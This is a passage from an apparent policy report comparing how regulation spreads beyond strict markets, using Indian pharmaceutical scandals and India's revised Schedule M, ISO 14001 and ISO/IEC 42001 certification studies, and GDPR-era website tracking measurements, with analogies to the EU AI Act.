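Later work offers only indirect evidence on this question. The 2024 study of three African countries classed 23.3% of its Indian-made generics as substandard, but it included no medicines bought in India, so it does not show whether Indian patients got better medicines from the same firms. Its Nigerian-made products also did worse than its Indian-made ones. *Low Prevalence of Substandard and Falsified Antimalarial and Antibiotic Medicines*, a 2017 study in Malawi, cites an earlier World Health Organization (WHO) survey in which local manufacturers' products failed more often than imports in several African countries. Bad medicines in a loosely regulated country therefore do not necessarily come from exporters who send their worst goods there.

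The strongest scepticism comes from a 2023 study in Senegal, *An absence of evidence breeds contempt*, which calls the widespread distrust of African-made and Asian-made medicines "largely unsubstantiated". However, it studied what people in the country's health system believed, and it criticises the lack of good measurements. Bate and colleagues' finding remains plausible but has not been replicated.

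### Ranbaxy's false records

Even the medicines an Indian firm made for the strict market did not always meet that market's rules. In May 2013 Ranbaxy USA, a subsidiary of the Indian generics maker Ranbaxy Laboratories, pleaded guilty to felony charges over medicines from two Indian plants, at Paonta Sahib and Dewas. Three of the seven counts were for breaches of food and drug law and four were for knowingly making false statements to the FDA, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Manufacturing Adulterated Drugs* (2013). The company paid $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. The US government's announcement, HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, called this the largest drug safety settlement with a generic manufacturer up to that time.

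The false statements concerned stability tests, which measure how long a medicine keeps its strength. A laboratory stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals of months. Ranbaxy admitted that it had tested some batches weeks or months after the dates it reported to the FDA. It had also run some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. The plant's stability programme met American rules on paper, but its results could not be used to determine how long the drugs would last.

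Ranbaxy kept distributing an acne drug for thirteen months after it failed stability testing, according to the law-firm summary *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*. Jamaica Observer's *Drug manufacturer agrees to US$500 million penalty* (2013) reported that the company had admitted selling "impure" drugs. That goes a little further than the plea, because American law treats a medicine as adulterated if the plant that made it broke good manufacturing practice, even if no one has found a fault in the medicine itself.

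Before the plea, the FDA had stopped Ranbaxy from importing more than 30 drugs, and in 2011 the company agreed to guarantee the accuracy of its data and accept outside oversight. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* describes a later injunction that kept products from the two plants out of the United States. The injunction covered only those plants and the US market, so it did not protect people who bought the plants' medicines in other countries. The civil settlement ended a whistleblower's lawsuit, and apart from what Ranbaxy admitted in the plea, no court decided whether the lawsuit's claims were true.

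One company's crimes show that an approval is weak evidence of what happens inside a plant, though not how common false records were among Indian exporters. A firm that follows a practice only on paper has little to extend to its home customers. AI regulators could have one advantage over the FDA, because they can rerun a test on a model in hours, while checking a two-year shelf life takes two years. But the AI Act lets most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, with nothing like the FDA's plant inspections.

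### The contaminated syrups of 2022 and 2025

Diethylene glycol is a poisonous industrial solvent that can contaminate the liquids manufacturers use as a base for syrups. Severe poisoning can cause kidney failure, brain damage and death within days, according to FDA (2025). Manufacturers keep the solvent out of their medicines by testing the raw materials and the finished product.

On 5 October 2022, the WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°6/2022* warned of four contaminated children's medicines in The Gambia and listed Maiden Pharmaceuticals, in the Indian state of Haryana, as their stated manufacturer. The WHO said the products were potentially linked to the deaths of 66 children. India's drug controller later told the WHO that its tests of Maiden's samples had found no such contamination, and the two sides never agreed on the cause.

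Maiden made these four products only for export to The Gambia, according to the Indian government statement in Indian Pharma Post's *Presss note on WHO Medical product alert regarding Maiden Pharmaceuticals*. India Today's *Maiden pharma, under WHO scanner for Gambia kids' deaths, flouted norms* (2022) reported that authorities had often found Maiden's products for Indian patients substandard too, which suggests that its quality problems were not confined to exports. The government's statement added that importing countries usually test such products before releasing them. That practice offers little protection in countries without a suitable laboratory.

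Maiden had a licence from its state government and claimed certificates for ISO 9001, a general management standard, and for the WHO's version of good manufacturing practice (WHO-GMP), according to Editorji's *Maiden Pharma* (2022). Indian authorities, not the WHO, issue WHO-GMP certificates to plants they judge to meet the WHO standard, and exporters show them to foreign buyers. Maiden sold mostly in Africa, South America and South East Asia. There is no sign that any American or European regulator had approved its plants.

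The second case occurred within India, where children in central and northern areas fell ill in September 2025 after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup from Sresan Pharmaceutical in Tamil Nadu. WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°5/2025* (2025) covered Coldrif and syrups from two other Indian manufacturers, Rednex and Shape Pharma. One batch of Coldrif contained 48.6 grams of diethylene glycol per 100 millilitres. The Express Tribune (2026) reports 24 children's deaths linked to the syrup.

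Indian authorities told the WHO that none of the three contaminated products had left the country, according to RAPS's *WHO raises alert over DEG contaminated cough syrup*, and the FDA confirmed that none had reached the United States. Sresan had made medicines under a state licence since 2011. Officials quoted by the Press Trust of India in Medical Dialogues' *Coldrif fallout* said that the national regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), had never audited the firm and did not have it in any database. After the deaths, state inspectors recorded 39 critical and 325 major violations at the plant, according to The South First's *Leaking equipment and non pharma materials*. A firm unknown to the national regulator is very unlikely to have held an American or European approval. The evidence is thinner for Rednex and Shape Pharma, because the official statements cover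 where their syrups went but not which approvals they held.

### Spread within a firm and between firms

The Maiden and Sresan cough syrup cases show that other Indian firms' compliance with American and European rules had done little to change practice at firms that did not sell there. The cases do not prove that Indian companies make safe medicines for rich countries and dangerous ones for everyone else. A company can do that only if it has already learned to meet the strict standard, and neither Maiden nor Sresan seems to have done so.

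Bradford's theory is mostly about how practices spread within a firm. Under the theory, a company without customers in strictly regulated markets has no reason to change. Practices have to reach such a company in some other way, perhaps through staff who change jobs, buyers who start asking for certificates, or a new law.

These other routes had not reached most of the industry. India has about 8,500 small and medium-sized medicine plants, of which about 2,000 hold WHO-GMP certificates, according to India Briefing's *India extends GMP compliance deadline to December 2025*. CDSCO's list for the end of 2025 has 90 certified manufacturers in Tamil Nadu, so Sresan was near firms that at least claimed to know how to make a safe syrup.

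Like Sresan, most AI companies in middle-income countries will have no customers in Europe. A start-up in Chennai that sells a symptom checker to local clinics has no reason to read the AI Act. But unlike a syrup maker, it may build its product on a large model from a developer that sells in Europe, and so benefit from whatever safeguards that developer trained into the model. It would still have to test the product on local patients and watch for errors after release.

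### India's revised rules for every plant

Schedule M of India's Drugs Rules sets good manufacturing practice. In December 2023 the health ministry replaced it with a version that follows the structure of the WHO's standard, according to the consultancy Laafon's *CDSCO Revised Schedule M* (2026). The new version requires a plant to look for risks before they cause a bad batch, review each product's record, and prove that its equipment and processes work as intended. It also adds controls on computerised records, process changes, complaints and contract manufacturing. A plant must approve its raw-material suppliers, which could keep a contaminated solvent out of production.

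The rules are partly taken from an international standard, and they apply even to firms that have never exported medicines. They do not give those firms access to strictly regulated markets. India has not joined PIC/S, through which many medicines regulators coordinate their inspections, and importing countries still carry out their own inspections.

Small firms got more time, on condition that they filed a plan for upgrading.

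| Plants | Date by which they had to comply |
|---|---|
| Turnover above 2.5 billion rupees | 28 June 2024 |
| Smaller firms that filed no upgrade plan | 28 December 2024 |
| Smaller firms that filed a plan by 11 May 2025 | 31 December 2025 |

The compliance company TeamLease RegTech estimated in December 2025 that only about 1,700 of 6,500 small plants without certification (26%) had submitted an upgrade plan or an analysis of their shortcomings. In Gujarat, 639 of 647 plants had filed, but in Himachal Pradesh, a centre of medicine production in the north, only 116 of 655 had applied to upgrade. By April 2026, Himachal's regulator had inspected 270 plants and found that about 70 were not operating, some because their owners had surrendered their licences.

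The national inspection figures look even worse. In February 2026 Rajeev Raghuvanshi, the head of CDSCO, said regulators had audited about 90% of India's cough syrup makers. Reuters and a later government statement put the number at about 1,100. *After Auditing 90% of Cough Syrup Units, CDSCO Tightens GMP Net* (Farhat, 2026) gives 1,250, which seems to be the total for all plants inspected. Raghuvanshi also said CDSCO had sent manufacturers about 850 notices in ten months ordering them to correct quality failures, and had received no satisfactory reply.

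In July he reported that more than 960 inspections of high-risk sites since late 2022 had led to about 860 enforcement actions (Farhat 2026, *860 High-Risk Pharma Units Face Regulatory Action Under Quality Drive*). A ministerial reply to parliament in August raised the totals to more than 1,040 premises and more than 950 actions, from warning letters to cancelled licences (Bajeli-Datt 2026, *'Erring pharma companies'*). These totals do not fit well with the 1,250 sites announced in February, so the agency has probably counted in more than one way.

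Inspectors chose sites with poor records or risky products, so these numbers do not mean that nine in ten Indian plants are bad. Most of the inspections also came before the revised Schedule M applied to every small firm, so the numbers do not measure its effect. Market tests, which give a broader picture, found 280 failing samples in July 2026, out of the thousands that central and state authorities test each month. But many failures are for faults such as slow dissolving, and few involve poison.

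Enforcement is still the weak point. CDSCO can inspect a plant and recommend action, but only the states can suspend or cancel a manufacturing licence. A state licensed Sresan and failed to tell CDSCO about it. Regulators also have too few staff to oversee more than 10,000 plants. India wrote a stricter rule before it had enough people to apply it everywhere, much as happened with the AI Act.

### The case against one rule for all

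Small manufacturers argue that a uniform standard will close plants and make medicines more expensive. A plant may need new air-handling and water systems as well as new paperwork, and a firm that sells cheap generics has little profit to pay for them. Policy Circle's *Revised Schedule M spells trouble for pharma MSMEs* warns that many of the more than 8,000 small firms could shut, harming employment and India's supply of affordable medicines. The government has responded partly by offering a subsidy for upgrades to firms with a turnover below 5 billion rupees.

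Himachal's idle plants give the argument some support, since they suggest that closures are already happening. However, the count does not separate firms that could not afford the new rules from firms that stopped for other reasons, and it does not cover prices. The rule is also meant to close some plants. When patients cannot tell a tested syrup from an untested one, a plant that skips the tests can undercut a plant that does them, and a common standard removes that advantage if enforced. Raghuvanshi argues that a plant unable to meet the revised rules should not make medicines at all.

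In November 2026 the ministry proposed relaxing parts of Schedule M for medicinal gases, empty gelatin capsules and disinfectants, after its advisers found that some provisions did not suit the way firms make these products, according to IANS's *Govt proposes pharma distribution norms, eases revised Schedule M rules* (2026).

India is also proposing harsher penalties. A draft of 28 October 2026 would let regulators immediately suspend a manufacturer's licence after a medicine fails a quality test. The Hindi newspaper Naidunia (2026) reports that Laghu Udyog Bharati, an association of small businesses, has objected in a letter to the prime minister. Rajesh Gupta, who heads its medicines committee, asked whether a company that makes 50 products should lose a licence because one batch dissolved slightly too slowly, before anyone had heard the company's side or repeated the test. Under current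 law, a manufacturer has 28 days to challenge the government's test result.

Gupta's association accepts immediate action where a medicine is adulterated or endangers patients' lives, so the dispute is mainly about minor faults. The draft may already separate serious faults from minor ones. Hindustan Times' *Makers of NSQ drugs may immediately lose their licences* (2026) describes suspension only for failures on specified parameters, while the association reads the draft as covering any medicine on the monthly list of failures.

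## Certificates that foreign buyers demand: ISO 14001 and ISO/IEC 42001

Maiden Pharmaceuticals, the stated maker of the contaminated syrups in The Gambia, claimed to hold an ISO 9001 certificate. Even a genuine certificate would have been weak evidence that any particular bottle was safe, because ISO 9001 is a management-system standard. Such a standard covers how a firm organises its work, including who is responsible for quality and how staff record and correct mistakes. The auditor checks that the firm has these procedures and follows them, but does not test whether the product meets a given level of safety.

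The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, writes these standards but does not certify firms. Auditing companies issue the certificates, and the firms they audit pay them. ISO launched its environmental management standard, ISO 14001, in 1996, and by the end of 2009 more than 220,000 facilities in over 150 countries held a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, which takes the same approach to artificial intelligence, only appeared in December 2023. ISO 14001 is therefore the better source of evidence on what certification changes inside a firm.

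A paint factory that wants an ISO 14001 certificate has to identify how it affects the air and water around it, set goals and check its progress, but it chooses most of the goals itself. Yin and Schmeidler (2009), in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, stress that the standard sets no level of performance, so two certified factories may pollute very different amounts. They contrast it with Performance Track, a voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Members had to report their results publicly every year, and the agency could remove a facility that made no progress.

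### From scope statement to surveillance visit

A firm begins by writing a scope statement, which names the sites and activities that its management system will cover. It then writes a policy, lists the risks within that scope, gives named people responsibility for them, and sets out procedures. Before the external audit, it has to run the system for a while, audit itself and have senior managers review the results.

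The outside audit usually has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the firm's documents and judges whether it is ready for the second. In the second, the auditor visits the firm, interviews staff and compares a sample of records with the written procedures. The firm must fix any serious gap before it receives the certificate, but a minor one may need only a plan for correction. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance visit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal.

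These visits give the firm some reason to keep the system running, but auditors see only a sample, generally on dates the firm knows in advance. *The dark side of ISO 14001* (Ferrón Vílchez, 2017) cites interviews with 189 employees about ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. Their main complaints included too much bureaucracy and a lack of rigour in outside audits.

The scope statement matters most for the choice between extension and separation, because one certificate may cover many sites or a single department. A software company in Pune might have 4,000 employees, of whom 300 build an AI system that processes claims for German insurers. If its scope statement covered "AI claims-processing services delivered from Building 2", the auditor would examine only the work of those 300 people, and not the team in Building 5 that sells an AI lending app to Indian banks. The company could truthfully advertise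 that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although the certificate would have no bearing on the lending product Indian borrowers get.

A narrow scope also tends to cost less, because there are fewer people and procedures to audit. ISO's guidance on the environmental standard discourages firms from excluding their most harmful activities from the scope, but firms still have plenty of freedom in setting it. The logo on a supplier's website doesn't show what the certificate covers, so a buyer who wants to know has to read the certificate's scope line.

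### Certificates along trade routes

Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged adoption of ISO 14001 in countries whose major export markets had themselves adopted the standard. Critics of globalisation have long argued that trade instead pushes countries to weaken their environmental standards, because factories can undercut their rivals by polluting more.

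Exporting spread ISO 14001 only to countries that sold mainly to places where many firms held the certificate. For AI, this suggests that a Vietnamese software company selling mostly to Japan will respond to what Japanese clients ask for, regardless of what European clients want.

However, the study does not fully test whether safety practice reaches people at home, because it measured adoption by country. A rise in adoption does not show which firms sought the certificate, how much of their business it covered, or whether they polluted less afterwards.

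Pollution controls adopted for foreign buyers also benefit people who live near the exporter. If a paint factory installs a filter to satisfy a Swedish customer, the river gets cleaner for its neighbours too, because the factory's waste water is the same whichever country buys the paint. In Bradford's terms, that benefit is nondivisible for physical reasons. Much of an AI developer's work has no such constraint. The same staff can review every output of a project for a German customer and none of the output of a project for an Indian one.

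Certificates can bring standards into a country, but they can also keep firms out of a market. In a working paper on ISO 9000, the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001, Clougherty and Grajek found that the standards increased trade between countries by signalling quality and giving buyers and sellers a common language. But the countries with many certificates, mainly European ones, gained the most. For countries with few, the cost of compliance made the standards a trade barrier. Some firms in those countries presumably withdrew from markets where buyers demanded certificates.

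### Practice behind the certificate

In the most relevant study of conduct, *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) examined what determined whether ISO-certified firms in China implemented the standard in substance or only symbolically. They found that firms chose their level of compliance strategically, based on what customers preferred, how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from customers.

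That is awkward for certification, because a certificate is supposed to spare the buyer from monitoring the supplier. If suppliers adjust their effort to the checking they expect from customers, they may do little to follow the standard in practice when a buyer relies on the certificate alone.

A hypothetical calculation shows why a firm might behave this way. Let the daily work behind the certificate cost *w* a year. If the firm neglects that work, its foreign customer finds out with probability *m* and takes away business worth *L*. A firm interested only in money does the work when

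*m* × *L* ≥ *w*

Suppose the work costs the firm *w* = $200,000 and neglect, if discovered, costs it *L* = $3 million. If the customer has a 5% chance of noticing neglect, the expected loss is $150,000, so the firm saves money by keeping the system only in its documents. If the customer starts sending its own engineers and the chance rises to 10%, the expected loss is $300,000, so the firm does the work. The auditor's surveillance visits increase *m*, the chance of discovery, only to the extent that they would expose the neglect.

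Such a firm has not internalised any norms, and its domestic customers benefit only if the production line or staff that the foreign customer monitors also serves them.

Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared the environmental performance of facilities with and without ISO 14001 and found no significant difference overall. Facilities that had implemented the standard well did better than their uncertified counterparts, but those that had implemented it badly did not. Ferrón Vílchez describes the poor implementers as firms that had invested little time or money in maintaining and updating their systems. The standard may therefore improve environmental performance when a firm implements it well, although well-run facilities may just be better at both implementing standards and controlling pollution.

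Yin and Schmeidler offer the clearest figures on how many certificate holders fall short, though for the United States. In 2005 and 2006 they sent a survey to 3,196 American holders of ISO 14001 certificates, and about 13% replied. Respondents answered three questions about how far their facility had integrated the standard into its daily operations, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a very large extent), and the researchers averaged the answers.

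| Integration into daily operations | Share of facilities |
|---|---|
| Large or very large extent (4 or above) | About 40% |
| Medium or lesser extent | About 32% |
| Little or no effort (part of the 32%) | Almost 11% |

The remaining facilities, a little over a quarter, fell between medium and large. These numbers are probably too favorable, because the respondents were the facilities' own environmental managers, who had reason to speak well of the system they ran. Managers who had let the system lapse were perhaps also less likely to reply. Since one in nine still admitted to making little or no effort, paper compliance can't be rare.

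Facilities that used the standard daily also reported more improvement. An extra point on the integration scale was associated with about 0.2 points more environmental improvement on a five-point scale. Setting clear performance goals and measuring progress towards them, which the researchers asked about separately, had a stronger association of about 0.3 points. Both results rely on the managers' own judgement. The researchers had hoped to use official records of toxic releases, but most respondents did not answer the question that would have identified their facility in the database.

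One possible sign of internalisation in the survey is that facilities reported slightly more improvement, about 0.05 points, for each additional year since certification. Habits may have formed as staff grew used to the system. But facilities certified earlier have also had more time to improve, and the sample did not include facilities that dropped the standard.

Ferrón Vílchez used an OECD survey of manufacturing facilities with at least 50 employees in seven countries, including Germany, Japan and Hungary. A third of the 1,961 facilities in her sample had ISO 14001. Those that showed more "symbolic" behaviour, by which she meant adopting environmental practices without achieving significant improvements, were more likely to hold the certificate. This fits the idea that firms with little improvement to show need a certificate most, but it does not prove it, since a facility that had cleaned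 up years earlier might also have little recent improvement to report.

### Evidence that certification does help

Potoski and Prakash reach a more favourable conclusion in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*. They analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. They compare the standard to a club whose members pay for the certificate and the work behind it, and share a good reputation that outsiders cannot use. On this view, a firm has a reason to take part even if nobody forces it to. But because all members share the reputation, each is also tempted to benefit from it without doing the work.

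In a later comparison of countries, *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) found that a 1% rise in ISO 14001 adoption went with about 0.064% lower sulphur dioxide emissions. The effect is small, but it suggests that the certificates are more than paperwork.

These findings are compatible with those of Aravind and Christmann. Suppose that 40% of certified plants cut their emissions by 10% because of the standard, and the other 60% change nothing. The average cut is 4%. A large study may detect it, but a smaller one may find no effect because plants' emissions also differ for many other reasons. Yin and Schmeidler likewise thought that uneven implementation might explain why earlier studies of ISO 14001 had reached contradictory results.

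The effect of ISO 14001 on pollution also depends on how strict a country's own regulations are, as Potoski and Prakash (2014) showed in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*. The American results may therefore be a poor guide to India or Vietnam. Of the studies of conduct discussed here, only Christmann and Taylor's is about firms in a middle-income country, and it attributes the most influence to foreign customers.

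### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 14001 but covers AI systems instead of emissions. A firm that develops, supplies or uses AI has to adopt a policy, assess the risks of its systems and decide how to treat them. It must also assess how those systems could affect individuals, groups and society. An annex lists 38 controls covering areas such as data quality, event logs and information for users. The firm records which controls it applies and must justify leaving any out.

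None of this specifies how well the AI has to work. Suppose the firm in Bangalore that ranks job applicants finds that its program wrongly rejects 12% of qualified women and 8% of qualified men. Under the standard, the firm should have a process for noticing this gap, weighing it and recording a decision, but the standard sets no limit on how large the gap can be. A conscientious firm would fix the program anyway, but another could document the gap, accept it and still hope to pass its audit.

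Public evidence about who holds ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is patchy. Infosys, one of India's largest software exporters, has announced that it has one. Such announcements are a poor basis for judging how far the standard has spread, because they seldom specify which teams and services the certificate covers. There is no reliable count of certified exporters in India, Vietnam or the Philippines. There also seems to be no published study, in any country, of how firms behave under ISO/IEC 42001, like those by Christmann and Taylor or Yin and Schmeidler on the older standards.

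Until there is one, the older studies support a cautious guess that some certified AI firms will do the required work daily and others will hardly do it at all, depending largely on whether an important customer checks. This may be too optimistic for domestic users, because AI work is easier to divide by client than factory waste.

However, AI compliance has an advantage over pollution control because much of the work can run automatically. Once engineers have built a bias test into the software that prepares each release, skipping it may take more effort than running it, and they can use the same test on the domestic version with little extra work. If certification does benefit domestic customers, it seems more likely to do so through shared tools like this than through the policy documents.

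### Safety terms in outsourcing contracts

A European client can write the safety practice into the contract instead of relying on a certificate. The wording greatly affects what the supplier must do.

The weakest term requires the supplier to hold ISO/IEC 42001. The supplier can meet it with a certificate even if the certificate's scope leaves out the service being bought. A better term names the service and requires the scope to include it. A still stronger term requires the supplier to test each release of the hiring program for different error rates between men and women, keep the gap below an agreed figure, and hand over the test data. The client can add a right to rerun the tests or inspect the supplier's records, a duty to report serious failures within a set time, and a right to end the contract. The client also needs the same terms to bind subcontractors, or the supplier could pass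 the work to a firm that never agreed to them.

In the calculation above, testing and inspection rights raise *m*, and the right to end the contract raises *L*. Both mattered in Christmann and Taylor's study. There is little public evidence on how often European clients use these rights for AI, or how often they demand ISO/IEC 42001 by name, partly because outsourcing contracts are usually confidential.

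Article 25 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of tools, components or services used in it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Many free and open-source components are exempt. A company in Manila that prepares training data for a German maker of hiring software could therefore take on European duties through its contract, even if the Act places few on it directly. But such a contract protects the German client's product, and the client has little reason to insist on company-wide practice. Unless it does, the Manila company may prepare data for Philippine customers as it always has.

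### Where the certificate falls short of the AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish that a product complies with the AI Act. Providers receive a presumption of conformity with the Act if they follow European standards that were written for it and that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption covers only the duties that those standards address. ISO/IEC 42001 was not written for this purpose, and the European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard for the quality management system that Article 17 requires.

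ISO/IEC 42001 also applies to an organisation as a whole, while the Act's high-risk duties apply to each system. The standard lets a firm set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Act requires firms to control risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a regulator can disagree with a firm about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. EU authorities can order a product off the market, whereas an auditor's sanction is to withdraw the certificate.

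A certified exporter would still have a head start. It could use its document control, staff training and internal audits in the European quality system, and its engineers could build on its existing risk assessments. It would then have to meet the high-risk duties for each system and complete the Act's own conformity assessment before putting that system on the EU market.

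## Websites that treat visitors differently by country after the GDPR

Websites are much easier for outsiders to check than certified firms, which outsiders can rarely see following the practices they were certified for. Anyone with computers in Mumbai and Frankfurt can open the same page on both and compare what loads. Researchers have done this with thousands of sites since the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, so online privacy is the best-measured digital case of firms choosing between extension and separation.

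### Trackers, consent banners and crawls

When a browser opens a newspaper's page, it fetches the article from the newspaper's server. Code in the page then makes the browser fetch items from other companies, such as an advertisement, a script that counts readers or a button for sharing the article. Each of these third-party requests gives the other company the visitor's internet address. The company may also send back a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the same browser later. A company with this kind of code, called a tracker, on thousands of sites can piece together what one person reads and buys, and use the record to aim advertisements at that person.

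The GDPR covers personal data of every kind and raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires a site to get the visitor's consent before it stores or reads any cookie that it doesn't strictly need. Sites usually ask with a banner, and if a site follows the law, its trackers load only after the visitor clicks "accept". This is an opt-in rule, whereas California's opt-out rule lets sites track visitors until they object.

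To compare countries, researchers use a crawler, a program that visits a long list of sites automatically. They run it on a rented server in, say, São Paulo, so that its visits appear to come from Brazil. The crawler opens each site in a clean browser, waits, logs every request the page makes and takes a screenshot. The researchers then match the logged addresses against public lists of known trackers and check the screenshot for a banner. They repeat this from other countries with the same sites. Since the sites and browser are the same each time, a large difference in the number of trackers probably comes from the visitor's apparent location.

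A request logged by a crawler shows that a visitor's data could have reached another company, but not what that company did with it. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) point out in *Global Web, Local Privacy?* that the absence of a request is better evidence, because the browser sent the tracker nothing. But a site can still pass data from its own server to another company's, which a crawler can't detect. Crawlers also tend to load only the front page, without logging in or buying anything, and they visit popular sites, whose owners can afford more lawyers than an ordinary small firm.

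### What changed in 2018

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from a year before the GDPR applied until six months after. In an early summary on VoxEU, an economics website, they reported that the number of third parties setting cookies fell suddenly, by 12.8% on sites with an EU web address ending, such as .fr, and by 5.5% on all others.

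The second number is weak evidence of extension because a web address is a poor guide to whether the GDPR applies. A shop in New York with a .com address may well sell to people in Paris. In the final article, the team therefore sorted the sites by where their owners and audiences were, and got smaller numbers.

| Site's owner | Site's audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Immediate change in third parties setting cookies |
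|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −3.1% |

Only the last row shows whether firms extended the rule to people it does not protect. The sites in that row, about 62% of the sample, each had an average of 6.5 third parties setting cookies, so a 3.1% fall amounts to about a fifth of one third party per site. By October 2018 the group had returned to its level from just before the GDPR. Cookie use then fell again in all four groups, around the time that Apple and Mozilla released browsers that blocked more third-party cookies.

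VoxEU's summary attributes a similar rebound, in third-party requests of all kinds, to legal uncertainty. In mid-2018 nobody knew how broadly regulators would apply the GDPR or how they would calculate fines, and a site could lower its risk by dropping trackers. Owners became comfortable with trackers again as official guidance appeared and competitors kept using them unpunished. If that is right, many of these firms dropped trackers as a precaution, in case the law applied to them. They had not internalised a norm of collecting less data, since the practice faded within months.

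The GDPR took effect everywhere on the same day, so the researchers had no proper comparison group. However, they found no significant change on piracy sites, whose owners presumably cared little about EU law, which makes it more likely that the GDPR caused the fall on other sites. The crawler ran in California, so the changes it recorded reached American visitors, even on European sites. A site that dropped its trackers only for Europeans would have looked unchanged, so the crawl could not count how many sites treated European visitors differently.

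Frankenreiter studied what websites promised by collecting weekly copies of 693 sites' privacy policies from November 2017 to October 2019 and comparing them using text analysis and his own reading. In spring 2018, Google and Facebook had announced new policies for users everywhere, which many commentators took as proof of the Brussels effect. He found that many American online services rewrote their policies, but only a small minority gave everyone terms that complied with the GDPR. Most of the services that made their policies comply deliberately limited at least some of the new protections to people in the EU.

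The two findings are compatible because they concern different things. Trackers are part of a page's shared code, so deleting one from the template removes it for visitors in both Paris and Manila, and keeping it for Manila would take extra work. A company can easily restrict a legal right, such as the right to have one's data deleted, by beginning the paragraph with "If you live in the European Union". This also limits how many people can send requests that staff must handle. The numbers are compatible too. An average fall of 3% could mean that about one site in thirty removed every tracker and the rest did nothing, which would also be a small minority.

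### The same sites seen from different countries

By January 2019, some sites were also using a visitor's location to decide whether to show a cookie banner. In *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices*, Van Eijk, Asghari and colleagues (2021) crawled about 1,500 sites from 18 countries in Europe and North America. Sites with a national address, such as .nl or .ca, treated visitors much the same wherever they came from, but on .com sites the odds of seeing a banner roughly doubled for a visitor inside the EU. This makes commercial sense because a Dutch news site has mostly Dutch readers and little to gain from a second version, while a .com site may have most of its visitors in places that don't require a banner.

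In *RegTrack*, Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026) report the largest gap in tracking. They visited 743 popular sites from eight places, with four browsers, and repeated each visit ten times. The crawler ignored any consent banner on one set of visits and clicked "accept" on another. In Chrome, before consent, a visitor in France encountered an average of 9.3 advertising and tracking domains per site, compared with 48.5 for a visitor in Ohio.

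These averages appear to cover only the sites that showed a banner, which were not the same sites in both places. But sites without a banner had a similar gap, averaging 8 to 10 tracking domains for visitors in the three EU locations and 37 to 58 in the other five, which included Mumbai and Singapore. Visitors in Mumbai therefore got a version of the web much closer to the American one than to the French one. Prasad, Vora and colleagues' *Work-in-Progress* (2026), the workshop edition of the study, reports the same pattern in the share of sites with a banner.

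| Visitor's location | Sites that showed a banner |
|---|---|
| France | 61% |
| Germany | 60% |
| Ireland | 60% |
| Canada (Quebec) | 35% |
| California | 28% |
| Singapore | 28% |
| India (Mumbai) | 25% |
| Ohio | 24% |

The visitor's location mattered more than the server's. Of 118 sites with servers in the United States, 61% showed a banner to visitors in France and 33% to visitors in Mumbai. The figures were closer for sites with servers in the EU, at 62% and 42%.

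The difference between France and Ohio shrinks once people click "accept". Accepting raised the average number of tracking domains from 9.3 to 33.9 in France, but only from 48.5 to 56.2 in Ohio. Prasad and colleagues cite a user study in which 72% of people accepted everything. If visitors in both places accepted at that rate, the average would be about 27 domains in France and 54 in Ohio. Visitors in France would then encounter half as many tracking domains as visitors in Ohio, compared with about a fifth as many before consent.

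Yu and colleagues got a similar result from ten countries in January 2025. Their crawler loaded 420 globally popular .com sites in every country, without clicking on banners. The sites made an average of 4.8 tracker connections for visitors in Germany or Spain, and 9.7 for visitors in the other eight countries. The average was lowest in Germany, at 4.2, and highest in the United States, at 11.7 for visits from Los Angeles. Brazil, India and South Africa fell in between, along with Canada, Singapore and South Korea.

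Yu and colleagues' totals are far below those of Prasad and colleagues, mainly because the teams counted differently. Yu and colleagues used one list of trackers, while the other team combined eight lists and flagged any domain that appeared on any of them. Brazil's number in one study is therefore not comparable with Mumbai's in the other. Both studies do support the conclusion that the same sites track Europeans much less than they track people elsewhere, at least until the Europeans consent.

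Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea all have opt-in laws similar to the EU's, according to Yu and colleagues, yet visitors there encountered more trackers on the global sites than visitors in Germany or Spain did. The owners of those sites already had a version that tracked less, but did not use it everywhere the law seemed to call for it.

### Whether the cost of separation explains extension

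The Brussels effect is supposed to work because running two versions of a product costs a firm more than running one. Websites are a good test of this because researchers can see which sites run two versions. In the decision rule for extension, *c* is the advertising income a site loses when it stops tracking a home visitor, *q* is the number of home visits, and *K* is the cost of telling visitors apart and serving them differently.

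Suppose that a site outside the EU earns an extra $2 per thousand domestic visits by tracking visitors, and that ending the tracking would bring in no other revenue to offset the loss. A site with 100 million domestic visits a year would lose $200,000 by applying the EU's rule to them, and one with a million would lose $2,000. If software that adapts the site to each country costs $5,000 a year, the large site would save money by buying it and continuing to track domestic visitors, while the small site would save money by applying the EU's rule to everyone.

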